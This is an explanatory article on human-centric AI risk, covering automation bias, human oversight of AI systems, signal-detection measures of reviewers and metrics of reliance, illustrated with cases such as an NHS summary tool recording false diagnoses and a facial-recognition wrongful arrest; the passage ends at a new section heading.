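# Human-centric AI risk: how trust, oversight and error interact when AI is used in high-stakes work

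## What human-centric AI risk is

Human-centric AI risk is the risk of harm from how people use, trust and supervise an AI system, together with the system's own errors. In much high-stakes work, a person still oversees the software or decides how to act on its output. For example, a clinician reads the scan result, a detective weighs the face match, and a driver watches the road while the car steers. Whether an error hurts anyone depends partly on what these people do. Researchers began studying the problem in cockpits, power stations and factories, decades before today's AI, and the field draws on psychology, engineering and law.

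A case from London shows how AI error and human oversight can interact. A general practice there was using Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that writes summaries for patients' records. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Annie recorded diabetes and suspected heart disease in a man who had neither, and included a made-up hospital address. He had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary left that out and described chest pain, shortness of breath and likely angina. The practice had a medical summariser whose job included reviewing such entries. According to an NHS representative who spoke to Fortune, the summariser spotted the mistake, got distracted, and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The patient then received an invitation to a diabetes screening. He found the false entry himself after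 asking for his full record.

The representative called this a one-off human error. That describes the last mistake reasonably well, but that mistake alone would not have caused the harm. The system wrote something false, and a person noticed and tried to correct it, but the correction failed. The false entry then led to a needless invitation, though a wrong drug or a missing allergy could have done far more harm. Human-centric AI risk covers this whole chain: whether the system errs, whether someone notices, whether someone intervenes, and whether harm follows.

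Even when people correctly overrule an AI system, others may still act on its output. In 2025, Omnilert's weapon-detection system flagged a student who was holding a bag of crisps at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to The Banner's timeline, safety staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert by 7:06 in the evening. At 7:17 the principal reported it anyway to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 and drew guns on the student.

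A person can also cause harm by overriding a correct output, which the system alone would not have done. A more accurate system improves only the first link in the chain, which is how often the system makes errors. The number of errors that survive review is the number the system makes multiplied by the share its reviewers miss, so a more accurate system with a less attentive reviewer can leave just as many.

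### Four roles for the person

"Checking the AI" means different things in different jobs. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished between people who approve an AI's output, people who monitor it and can step in, and people who make the decisions themselves while the AI only supports them. A fourth role is now common too, in which the person sees only the cases that the system passes on.

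A person who takes advice from an AI treats its output as one opinion and makes the decision themselves. To do this well, they need their own view and need to know what the system actually looked at. Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, did not know this when they were looking for a bank-fraud suspect. Police in neighbouring West Fargo gave them a facial-recognition lead from software that had linked the photograph on a fake ID to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* quotes Fargo's police chief saying that his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos. A match on a fake ID shows at best whose picture is on the card, not who carried it into the bank. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that a detective also made a comparison,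 writing in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect on facial features, body type and hairstyle.

Lipps spent more than five months in jail, part of it while Tennessee resolved unrelated probation matters, before prosecutors dropped the charges. Bank records had placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Her lawsuit alleges that she did not look like the woman in the footage, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies her allegations and has asked a federal court to dismiss the case. Hers is one of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.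 Calculating an error rate from that count would require knowing how many searches police ran.

Reviewing a draft is different work because the AI has already produced the record, letter or filing, and the reviewer has to find what is wrong or missing. The London summary read like a normal record entry, and only someone who checked it against the hospital's own account could see that the tonsillitis had been left out. The reviewer needs the source material and enough time to compare the two. Many clinicians now have this role because of AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into notes. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the patient body Healthwatch England had found scribes making mistakes in both drug names and diagnoses. Twenty-seven AI scribe products are in use, and none is regulated as a medical device.

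A system that acts on its own, such as a self-driving car, keeps going until someone stops it, whereas a draft does nothing until someone approves it. The person monitoring the system must stay attentive through long periods when nothing happens, recognise trouble while there is still time to act, and already understand the situation when they take control. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind may wander even if they intend to pay attention.

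Sending people only the difficult cases may relieve the boredom. Sterz and colleagues describe one version, conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of possible answers built to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it has several, a person picks among them. Limiting people's choice to the proposed set has made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. The person needs expertise, because most of the cases they see are hard. They also can't catch errors the system makes confidently, because those cases never reach them, so safety depends on how well the system sorts the cases.

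One person can hold several of these roles in a day. A radiologist may take a tool's advice on one scan, correct its draft report on the next, and tell the hospital's safety officer about a pattern of false alarms.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability, trust and reliance are different things, but people often use the words interchangeably, which causes confusion. Reliability is how often the system is right on a given kind of case. Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on the system. Reliance is what the person does with an output, whether they follow, change or reject it.

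In an invented example, an AI tool checks 1,000 head scans for bleeding, 100 of them from patients who have had brain surgery. It is right on 873 of the 900 ordinary scans and 60 of the 100 surgical ones, or 933 in all. A radiologist who expects it to be right about 93% of the time is correct on average but greatly overestimates its accuracy on surgical patients, where it is wrong 40% of the time. Even if she learns this and stops trusting the tool on those patients, she may still sign off whatever it reports at four in the morning with forty scans waiting, because the hospital has not given her time to do anything else. She would then rely on the tool as much as before, even though her trust now matches its reliability.

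Researchers use "trust calibration" to mean how well people's trust in a system matches its reliability, both overall and case by case. The night shift shows why people with well-calibrated trust can still miss errors, and why a questionnaire about trust cannot replace observing what they do.

The errors themselves have settled names, which the same scanning tool can illustrate.

| Term | Meaning | With the head-scan tool |
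|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Acting on a wrong AI output | Treating a bleed that the tool marked and that is not there |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the AI did not flag it | Sending home a patient whose bleed the tool left unmarked |
| Over-reliance | Accepting wrong outputs | Either of the mistakes above |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting right outputs | Dismissing a true flag as another false alarm |
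| Automation bias | A tendency to favour automated output over contrary information | Discounting a patient's symptoms because the tool reported a clear scan |
| Automation complacency | Reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked | Glancing at scans more briefly after months without a missed bleed |

Automation bias and complacency are tendencies, and one can occur without the other. A person can show automation bias by deferring to a system the first time they use it, but complacency develops only after the system has a record of success. A single bad outcome isn't enough to establish either one. If a radiologist misses a bleed that an AI tool also missed, relying on the tool may have made her less vigilant, or the bleed may have been too faint for her to find even without it. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing how she reads scans with and without the tool.

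### Where the ideas come from

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the machinery and taking over when it fails. But an operator who mostly watches loses practice, and must take over when the plant is behaving strangely. Sterz and colleagues point to a similar irony in AI-based diagnosis, where developers try to overcome the imperfections of human experts and then appoint those experts to supervise the system.

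Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without regard for human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. This matters for assigning blame, because some missed errors can be traced to those designers and managers. They also noted that trust, workload and risk all influence whether people use automation, and that individuals differ so much that their use is hard to predict. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), likewise started from the finding that operators often both under-use automated aids and rely on them too much.

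In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as central to explaining why people rely on automation. They describe it as a learned attitude that guides reliance but does not fully determine it. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See proposed appropriate reliance as the design goal because more trust would have helped the mills but would not have made the ship safer.

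All of this predates modern AI, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information, persists with the new tools. Earlier research on aviation and monitoring tasks found that people using non-AI systems overlooked problems the systems failed to flag and acted on their incorrect advice. For AI, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence from highly automated tasks and from assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They add that evidence of the bias with generative AI, the kind that writes text, has accumulated since January 2025.

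Bengio and colleagues' main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The finding about attitudes is an association, since researchers can't assign attitudes at random, and labelling data is very different from reading scans. Bengio and colleagues say that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

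### Human oversight

Institutions usually respond to AI error with human oversight, which means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, defines oversight more fully as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds if harms become less likely and less severe.

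Oversight has to be deliberate under this definition, so the London patient who discovered his false diagnosis was not overseeing anything. Nobody had given him the task, the training or a place in the process. Oversight is effective only if it reduces harm, so a reviewer's signature alone doesn't show that it was effective.

Sterz and colleagues had earlier set out what an individual overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The London summariser apparently knew what was wrong and could fix it, but was distracted and did not follow through. The Fargo detectives did not know what the software had compared. The reviewers at Kenwood could cancel an alert, but cancelling it did not let them control who phoned the police afterwards.

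Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight, each harder than the one before. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, so they must already understand what is going on. *Error detection* is harder because a system can be wrong while appearing to work normally. Success depends on whether the error is detectable at all, whether this person can detect it, and whether the available intervention works. *Synergy*, the top level, requires the person to override wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that human and AI together do better than either would alone.

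The head-scan example shows how the upper two levels differ. The tool made 67 errors in 1,000 scans. A radiologist who corrects 40 of them has detected errors. But if she also overturns 50 of the tool's correct answers, patients end up with 77 wrong results and would have been better off with the tool alone.

The three levels are a conceptual framework, not a measured result. Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found unclear responsibilities but did not test whether using the template reduced harm. Critics cited by Sterz and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet reliably combine people and AI systems to outperform either working alone, and worry that oversight mainly serves to legitimise imperfect systems. Gaube and colleagues share part of this worry, because an organisation can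 create an illusion of control by making a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

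## Error-catching as a detection task, and how reliance is measured

A person who reviews AI output looks for wrong outputs among right ones, much as a baggage screener looks for knives among harmless items. Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, which starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, because someone who changed every output would catch every error but also spoil every right one.

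These rates give two measures of the reviewer's judgment. Sensitivity (d') is how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion (c) is how much evidence of a fault they need before they intervene.

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and that suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width, centered at a higher level, for wrong ones. The distance between the two peaks is d'. The reviewer intervenes when suspicion passes a threshold, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A reviewer with a positive c is called conservative and needs a lot of evidence to intervene, while one with a negative c is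 called liberal and intervenes readily.

A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong outputs and changes 10% of right ones has a d' of about 1.53 and a c of about 0.51. If they became more suspicious and moved c to zero, they would catch 78% of wrong outputs, but they would also change 22% of right ones. Their d' would stay the same, because they would be no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

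### How many errors remain after review

Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases. Suppose also that intervening always mends a wrong output and always spoils a right one, as happens in a yes-or-no decision, where the only alternative to the system's answer is the opposite answer. The reviewer misses a share 1 − H of the wrong outputs, which leaves e(1 − H). They also change a share F of the right outputs, which adds (1 − e)F. The error rate after review is therefore

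e(1 − H) + (1 − e)F

Suppose the reviewer with H = 0.6 and F = 0.1 checks 1,000 cases from a system that is wrong 5% of the time. The system makes 50 errors, and the reviewer catches 30 and misses 20. But they also spoil 95 of the 950 right outputs, so 115 cases (11.5%) end up wrong, more than double the number without review. If the same person reviews 1,000 cases from a system that is wrong 20% of the time, they miss 80 of the 200 errors and spoil 80 of the 800 right outputs. Review then lowers the error rate from 20% to 16%.

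Review helps when the errors it removes, eH, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − e)F. Rearranged, the break-even condition is

H/F > (1 − e)/e

This reviewer's H/F is 6, so they improve on any system that errs more than one time in seven (about 14%) and worsen the results of any system that errs less often. To improve on a system that errs 1% of the time, a reviewer would have to catch wrong outputs at more than 99 times the rate at which they change right ones.

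The formula rests on strict assumptions. Many reviewers who doubt an output check it against the source before they change anything, so a false alarm may only lose them time. A reviewer may also notice a wrong drug dose and replace it with another wrong dose. If only a share m of catches lead to a right answer, mH replaces H and the condition becomes harder to meet.

Still, experiments have found that people can make a good system's answers worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The AI was right 90% of the time, but the participants' final answers were right 81% of the time, so the error rate rose from 10% to 19%. The formula implies that participants overturned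 somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of the AI's right answers.

The researchers then lowered the AI's reliability to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Now the participants did better than the AI, though worse than the unaided answers that half of them had given before seeing its advice. In the last block every output was wrong, so the share of right answers was simply the hit rate, 58%. Participants let through 42% of the errors of a system that was never right. (In that block the researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture, as a further clue that something was broken.)

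A lie-detection experiment shows a similar pattern outside medicine. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen truth, where 0.5 is guesswork. An accurate model scored 0.90 alone, while people guided by it scored 0.76. A poor model scored 0.54 and people guided by it scored 0.57, which was not a significant gain. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold chosen, so a bad threshold alone can't explain why people separated lies from truths less well than the accurate model did.

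### Where the criterion should be

The reviewer who turned 5% of errors into 11.5% was intervening too readily for a system that good. To leave as few errors as possible, they should intervene only when an output is more likely wrong than right, and when errors are rare that takes strong evidence. If misses and false alarms have different costs, the best criterion under the bell-curve assumptions is

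best c = (1/d') × ln[ (1 − e)/e × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. With equal costs and a d' of 1.53, the best c is 0.90 when the system errs 20% of the time and 1.92 when it errs 5% of the time. At 20%, the reviewer would then catch 45% of the errors and leave 14.9% of cases wrong, slightly better than the 16% above. At 5%, they would catch only about 13% of the errors and leave 4.7% wrong. So the best this person can do with a fairly reliable system is to leave it almost entirely alone, and the gain over no review at all is tiny.

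Misses and false alarms are rarely equally harmful, though. Sending home a patient with a bleed in the brain is far worse than ordering a scan that turns out to be clear. At a 5% error rate, the original reviewer (H = 0.6, F = 0.1) reduces total harm if a miss is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. If it is about 8.6 times as harmful, the reviewer's criterion of 0.51 is the best one. The same reviewer can therefore do more harm than good or be close to ideal, depending on how much worse we judge a miss to be, and the formula can't settle that. Anyone who scores reviewers on accuracy has already made this judgment, because accuracy treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

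According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on automated diagnosis suggests that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but less than the improvement warrants, so they fall further short of the best achievable performance. The heart-sound participants fit this pattern while their AI was working well.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a finding known as the prevalence effect. In one artificial baggage-screening task, cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%.

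People miss more targets when targets are rare, mainly because they want more evidence before reporting one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which targets appeared 1–30% of the time with one in which they appeared 40–60% of the time. When targets were rare, people's criterion, or threshold for reporting a target, became more conservative by an average of 1.80 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from distractors, showed no reliable change. Professional radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices in this respect. The 1.80 figure is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

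The shift was also larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of correct "nothing there" answers reinforces the expectation that targets are scarce. Many people whose jobs involve searching for targets get little immediate feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate the effect.

The shift is sensible if all errors are equally serious. Under the formula for the best criterion, a screener should be more cautious about intervening as faults become rarer, and so should demand more evidence when knives are rare. The shift becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, which is usually why an organisation employs the screener.

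Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce misses when targets are rare, because rarity makes all of the reviewers more likely to miss them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that miss rates fell and false alarms rose as targets became more common. Combining several people's judgments reduced both kinds of error in most conditions. But in one study, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of cases contained one, and pooling more judgments did not reduce that miss rate. This is because majority voting doesn't help when each reviewer is more likely to miss a target than to catch it. If three independent reviewers each miss 60% of targets, their majority vote misses 65%.

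All these people were looking for objects or events, which leaves open whether the effect extends to mistakes made by an AI. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested this fairly directly. Online participants looked for a perfect T among similar shapes, with help from a simulated AI that drew a box around each T it supposedly found. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy from 50% to 95%. Even a poor AI helped people on the cases it got right, but people became less likely to notice its errors when its accuracy was very high. They did much worse when the AI had left a T unmarked than when it had boxed the wrong shape, because an unmarked T has no box to show them where to look.

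This is good evidence that people are more likely to miss an AI error when errors are rare, at least in a simple search task, but weaker evidence that rarity itself is the cause. A more accurate AI also gives people better reason to believe its boxes, so participants may have relied on the AI more, needed more evidence before calling something an error, or both.

Rarity causes a different problem when an AI passes only its difficult cases to a person. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three standard methods for choosing those cases on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. With the system set to hand over about 10% of all cases, the methods handed over 38% to 48% of the rare ones. The person reviewing them therefore sees a much higher proportion of rare cases than occurs in the clinic.

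Pesenti and colleagues then gave 226 people 150 galaxy images each, all of which a system had declined to classify. People who received a heavily skewed set did worse than those who received a balanced one, but their accuracy fell on the *common* class, whichever class that was. The prevalence effect predicts more misses of the rare class. People may instead have expected a rough balance and changed right answers to restore it, as students in a multiple-choice exam begin to doubt a sixth "B" in a row. An exploratory analysis favoured this explanation. Either way, the reviewer's H and F depend partly on which cases the system sends, so an organisation can't assume that values measured on a balanced test set will hold at work.

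### What sensitivity depends on

Moving the criterion only trades misses for false alarms. To catch more errors without flagging more correct outputs as wrong, the reviewer needs a higher d', which depends on the available evidence as well as the reviewer's skill. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, give three preconditions for successful monitoring.

To detect an error, a reviewer needs cues while there is still time to act. A cue is anything that points to a fault, such as a mismatch between the output and an outside source, a broken rule of the field, or a valid estimate of the system's confidence. Without the hospital's letter, for example, the reviewer of an AI-written summary has a d' close to zero for missing diagnoses, however hard they concentrate.

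The person must then detect the cue. A crowded screen, too little time or poor training can prevent this even when the information is in view. Finally, they must interpret the cue correctly. A radiologist may see that a tool's confidence score has dropped and attribute this to a blurry image, when the patient actually belongs to a group on which the tool does badly. The person's prior beliefs affect their interpretation, and so do the consequences they expect to face from an error or an intervention, so this last precondition affects the criterion as well as sensitivity.

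### Equal accuracy, different criteria

Two reviewers can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose two forensic analysts each judge 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs of fingerprints. One correctly identifies 90 of the matches but also declares 30 non-matching pairs to be matches. The other identifies 70 and wrongly declares 10. Both are right on 160 of the 200 pairs and have a d' of 1.81, but the first has a criterion of −0.38 and the second +0.38, and the first would implicate three times as many innocent people.

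Benk and Miller (2026) found in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* that the design of an AI tool can shift people's criterion in this way. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no AI help. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either on its own, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

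The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than the group without AI. This threshold, called the criterion, was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with an explanation added. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as people working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for the group with a bare recommendation. Measuring only accuracy and speed would not have revealed the differences in criterion.

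In this experiment, a "hit" meant finding the theme, not catching an AI error. The result therefore shows that recommendations changed how much evidence people wanted before saying yes, but it does not directly show how readily they would overrule the AI. Benk and Miller also report that people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but the same shift in criterion. They take this to mean that expertise does not protect against the shift, but all the participants were lay people who judged 20 puzzles each, so it is uncertain how far this applies to professionals. A face-matching study, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gives some support for the general pattern. Wrong AI predictions reduced people's sensitivity and usually made their criterion more liberal, although one experiment was an exception.

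A reviewer can also get a high accuracy score without checking anything. Someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 95% of the time will score 95%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) calls the score available by copying the AI the "AI floor", and proposes signal detection theory for scoring tasks in which people check AI work. Researchers can apply the same measures to a whole workflow, such as the hybrid confirmation tree, which brings in a second person when the first disagrees with the AI.

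### Measures of reliance

H and F describe how the final answer relates to the AI's output, so they don't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers ask the person for a first answer, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) lists the possible combinations of these three and the names that different research groups give them. The table applies two of these naming schemes to an invented doctor who judges whether each of 100 scans shows a bleed.

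| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Scans | Name if the first answer is ignored | Name if the first answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
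| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | None |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | None |

The doctor was right on 70 scans at first, the AI was right on 80, and the doctor's final answer was right on 80. The traditional measures don't use the doctor's first answer. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice the doctor ended up agreeing with, 14 out of 20, or 70%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice the doctor ended up rejecting, 6 out of 80, or 7.5%. In signal detection terms, the over-reliance rate is 1 − H and the under-reliance rate is F. H/F is 0.30/0.075, or 4, and (1 − e)/e is also 4, which is why the doctor's final answer was right as often as the AI.

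The 70% over-reliance rate may overstate the AI's influence, because on 10 of those 14 scans the doctor had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The advice may have reassured them, or they may have ignored it, and we can't tell which from their answers alone. The same is true of the 60 scans on which the doctor and the AI were both right. For this reason, in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) count reliance only when the person's first answer differs from the advice.

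Two measures developed by Schemmer and colleagues follow this rule:

relative AI reliance = (switches from a wrong first answer to right advice) / (all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice)

relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept against wrong advice) / (all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice)

For the invented doctor, relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 0.60. A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both. Someone who always deferred to the AI would score 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never deferred would score the reverse, so the two numbers should be reported together.

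Another scheme, by Cabitza and colleagues, uses odds ratios calculated over all cases. Its "automation bias" ratio compares the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it, here (4/96) / (6/94), or 0.65. A value above 1 would mean that people gave up right answers for wrong advice more often than they kept them. Its "detrimental algorithmic aversion" ratio compares the odds of refusing right advice with the odds of accepting it, here (6/94) / (14/86), or 0.39. Confusingly, the scheme calls a switch to correct advice "beneficial over-reliance", though other researchers would consider such a switch appropriate.

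When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the doctor first estimates the volume of a bleed at 20 millilitres, the AI estimates 40 and the doctor settles on 35, the doctor has moved 15 of the 20 millilitres towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.75. For a yes-or-no answer, the weight is 1 if the doctor switches and 0 if the doctor doesn't. On the 30 scans where doctor and AI disagreed, the doctor switched 18 times, so the average weight is 0.60. The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, which is the agreement problem again. The weight also doesn't depend on whether the advice was accurate.

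The two relative measures can show differences that a single accuracy figure would not. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose a cold, influenza or dengue fever from lists of symptoms, with help from two AI models. They had trained one model on equal numbers of each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. They picked the examples so that each model was right exactly half the time. With the balanced model, relative AI reliance averaged 0.55 and relative self-reliance 0.58. With the dengue-heavy model, they were 0.12 and 0.75. People usually kept their right answers when this model's advice was wrong, but they took only about an eighth of the advice that would have corrected them.

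Some of that resistance was reasonable, since the instructions had described dengue as very rare in Europe and the model kept suggesting it. But over the 60 trials with this model, participants also began to choose dengue more often before seeing the advice. They seem to have gradually adopted the model's bias even while resisting its advice in individual cases. Comparing first and final answers within each trial would not reveal this, because the first answer was no longer independent of the AI.

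Asking for a first answer also makes people think for themselves before seeing the advice. This is a known technique for reducing over-reliance, so the measurement may change the reliance it is supposed to measure. In ordinary work nobody records a first answer, but a hospital can still estimate H and F if it knows which outputs are wrong, for instance because it planted some errors itself.

### The objection of Guo and colleagues

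Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, lacks a proper statistical basis. People don't know whether the advice is right when they decide, so a sensible person can only follow it when it is more likely to be right than their own answer, and will sometimes end up with the wrong answer. The usual definition counts each of these errors as a failure of reliance. It also treats all failures alike, whether the AI was slightly or vastly more likely to be right than the person.

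The same experiments can lead to contradictory conclusions about reliance. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, they would have done better by always following its advice, which suggests under-reliance. But researchers who examine these experiments often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues therefore separate how *often* a person follows the AI from how well they choose *when* to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person's actual performance, B, with three scores that an ideally rational decision-maker could achieve:

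- The baseline, R₀, is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- The benchmark, R, is the score from making the best choice between the two answers on every case, given all the information available.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The gap between R and R₀ is the most that person and AI can gain by combining their answers. The framework expresses the shortfall as a share of that gap:

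reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

In the doctor's 100 scans, always following the AI gives 80 right answers, so R₀ is 80. If the scans contain enough information to settle every disagreement, R is 90, because the doctor and the AI were both wrong on the other 10. The doctor followed the AI in 18 of the 30 disagreements, a reliance level of 60%. A perfect chooser would have followed it in 20, or 67%. A perfect chooser limited to following the AI 18 times would have got 88 scans right, and the doctor got 80. Reliance loss is therefore (90 − 88)/10, or 0.2, and discrimination loss is (88 − 80)/10, or 0.8.

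This doctor had an over-reliance rate of 70% by the traditional measure, but slightly *under*-relied on the AI by Guo and colleagues' definition. That under-reliance caused little of the loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong scans, which a general instruction to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not fix.

Guo and colleagues found much the same when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI of similar ability. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little, and nearly all the loss was discrimination loss. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person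 would have gained little by using their own judgment. That experiment could hardly have shown people and AI outperforming the AI alone, whatever the participants did.

The framework requires the person's first answer and allows only a choice between that answer and the AI's, so it cannot represent someone who reads both and thinks of a third. The benchmark is also hard to estimate. If every case is unique, as with free text, a calculation from the data can treat each outcome as if it had been knowable in advance, which makes R too high and human judgment look worse than it was. The figure of 90 for the doctor has this flaw. Guo and colleagues used this kind of calculation for their main results, then checked them with a more cautious one that groups similar cases, and reached the same conclusions.

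### Why trust questionnaires are a poor substitute

Trust ratings are much easier to collect than behavioural evidence, but they are a poor substitute for it because people sometimes rely on a system they don't trust, as the radiologist on the night shift did when there was no time to check. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may also trust a system highly without having assessed its advice. Discrimination loss depends entirely on which outputs someone accepts, and a single trust rating doesn't measure that. Behavioural evidence also has limits. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that they reviewed, 20 tested novices, and researchers still disagree about which measures to use.

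The heart-sound experiment shows that people's stated trust in an AI can change much less than their behaviour. As the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, average trust fell only about a tenth, from 3.40 to 3.03. But the reported accuracy figures imply that participants' final answers differed from the AI's at least twice as often in the last block (58% of cases) as in the first (at most 29%). Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes, only 37.5% said they had noticed any.

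## Why people follow wrong AI advice

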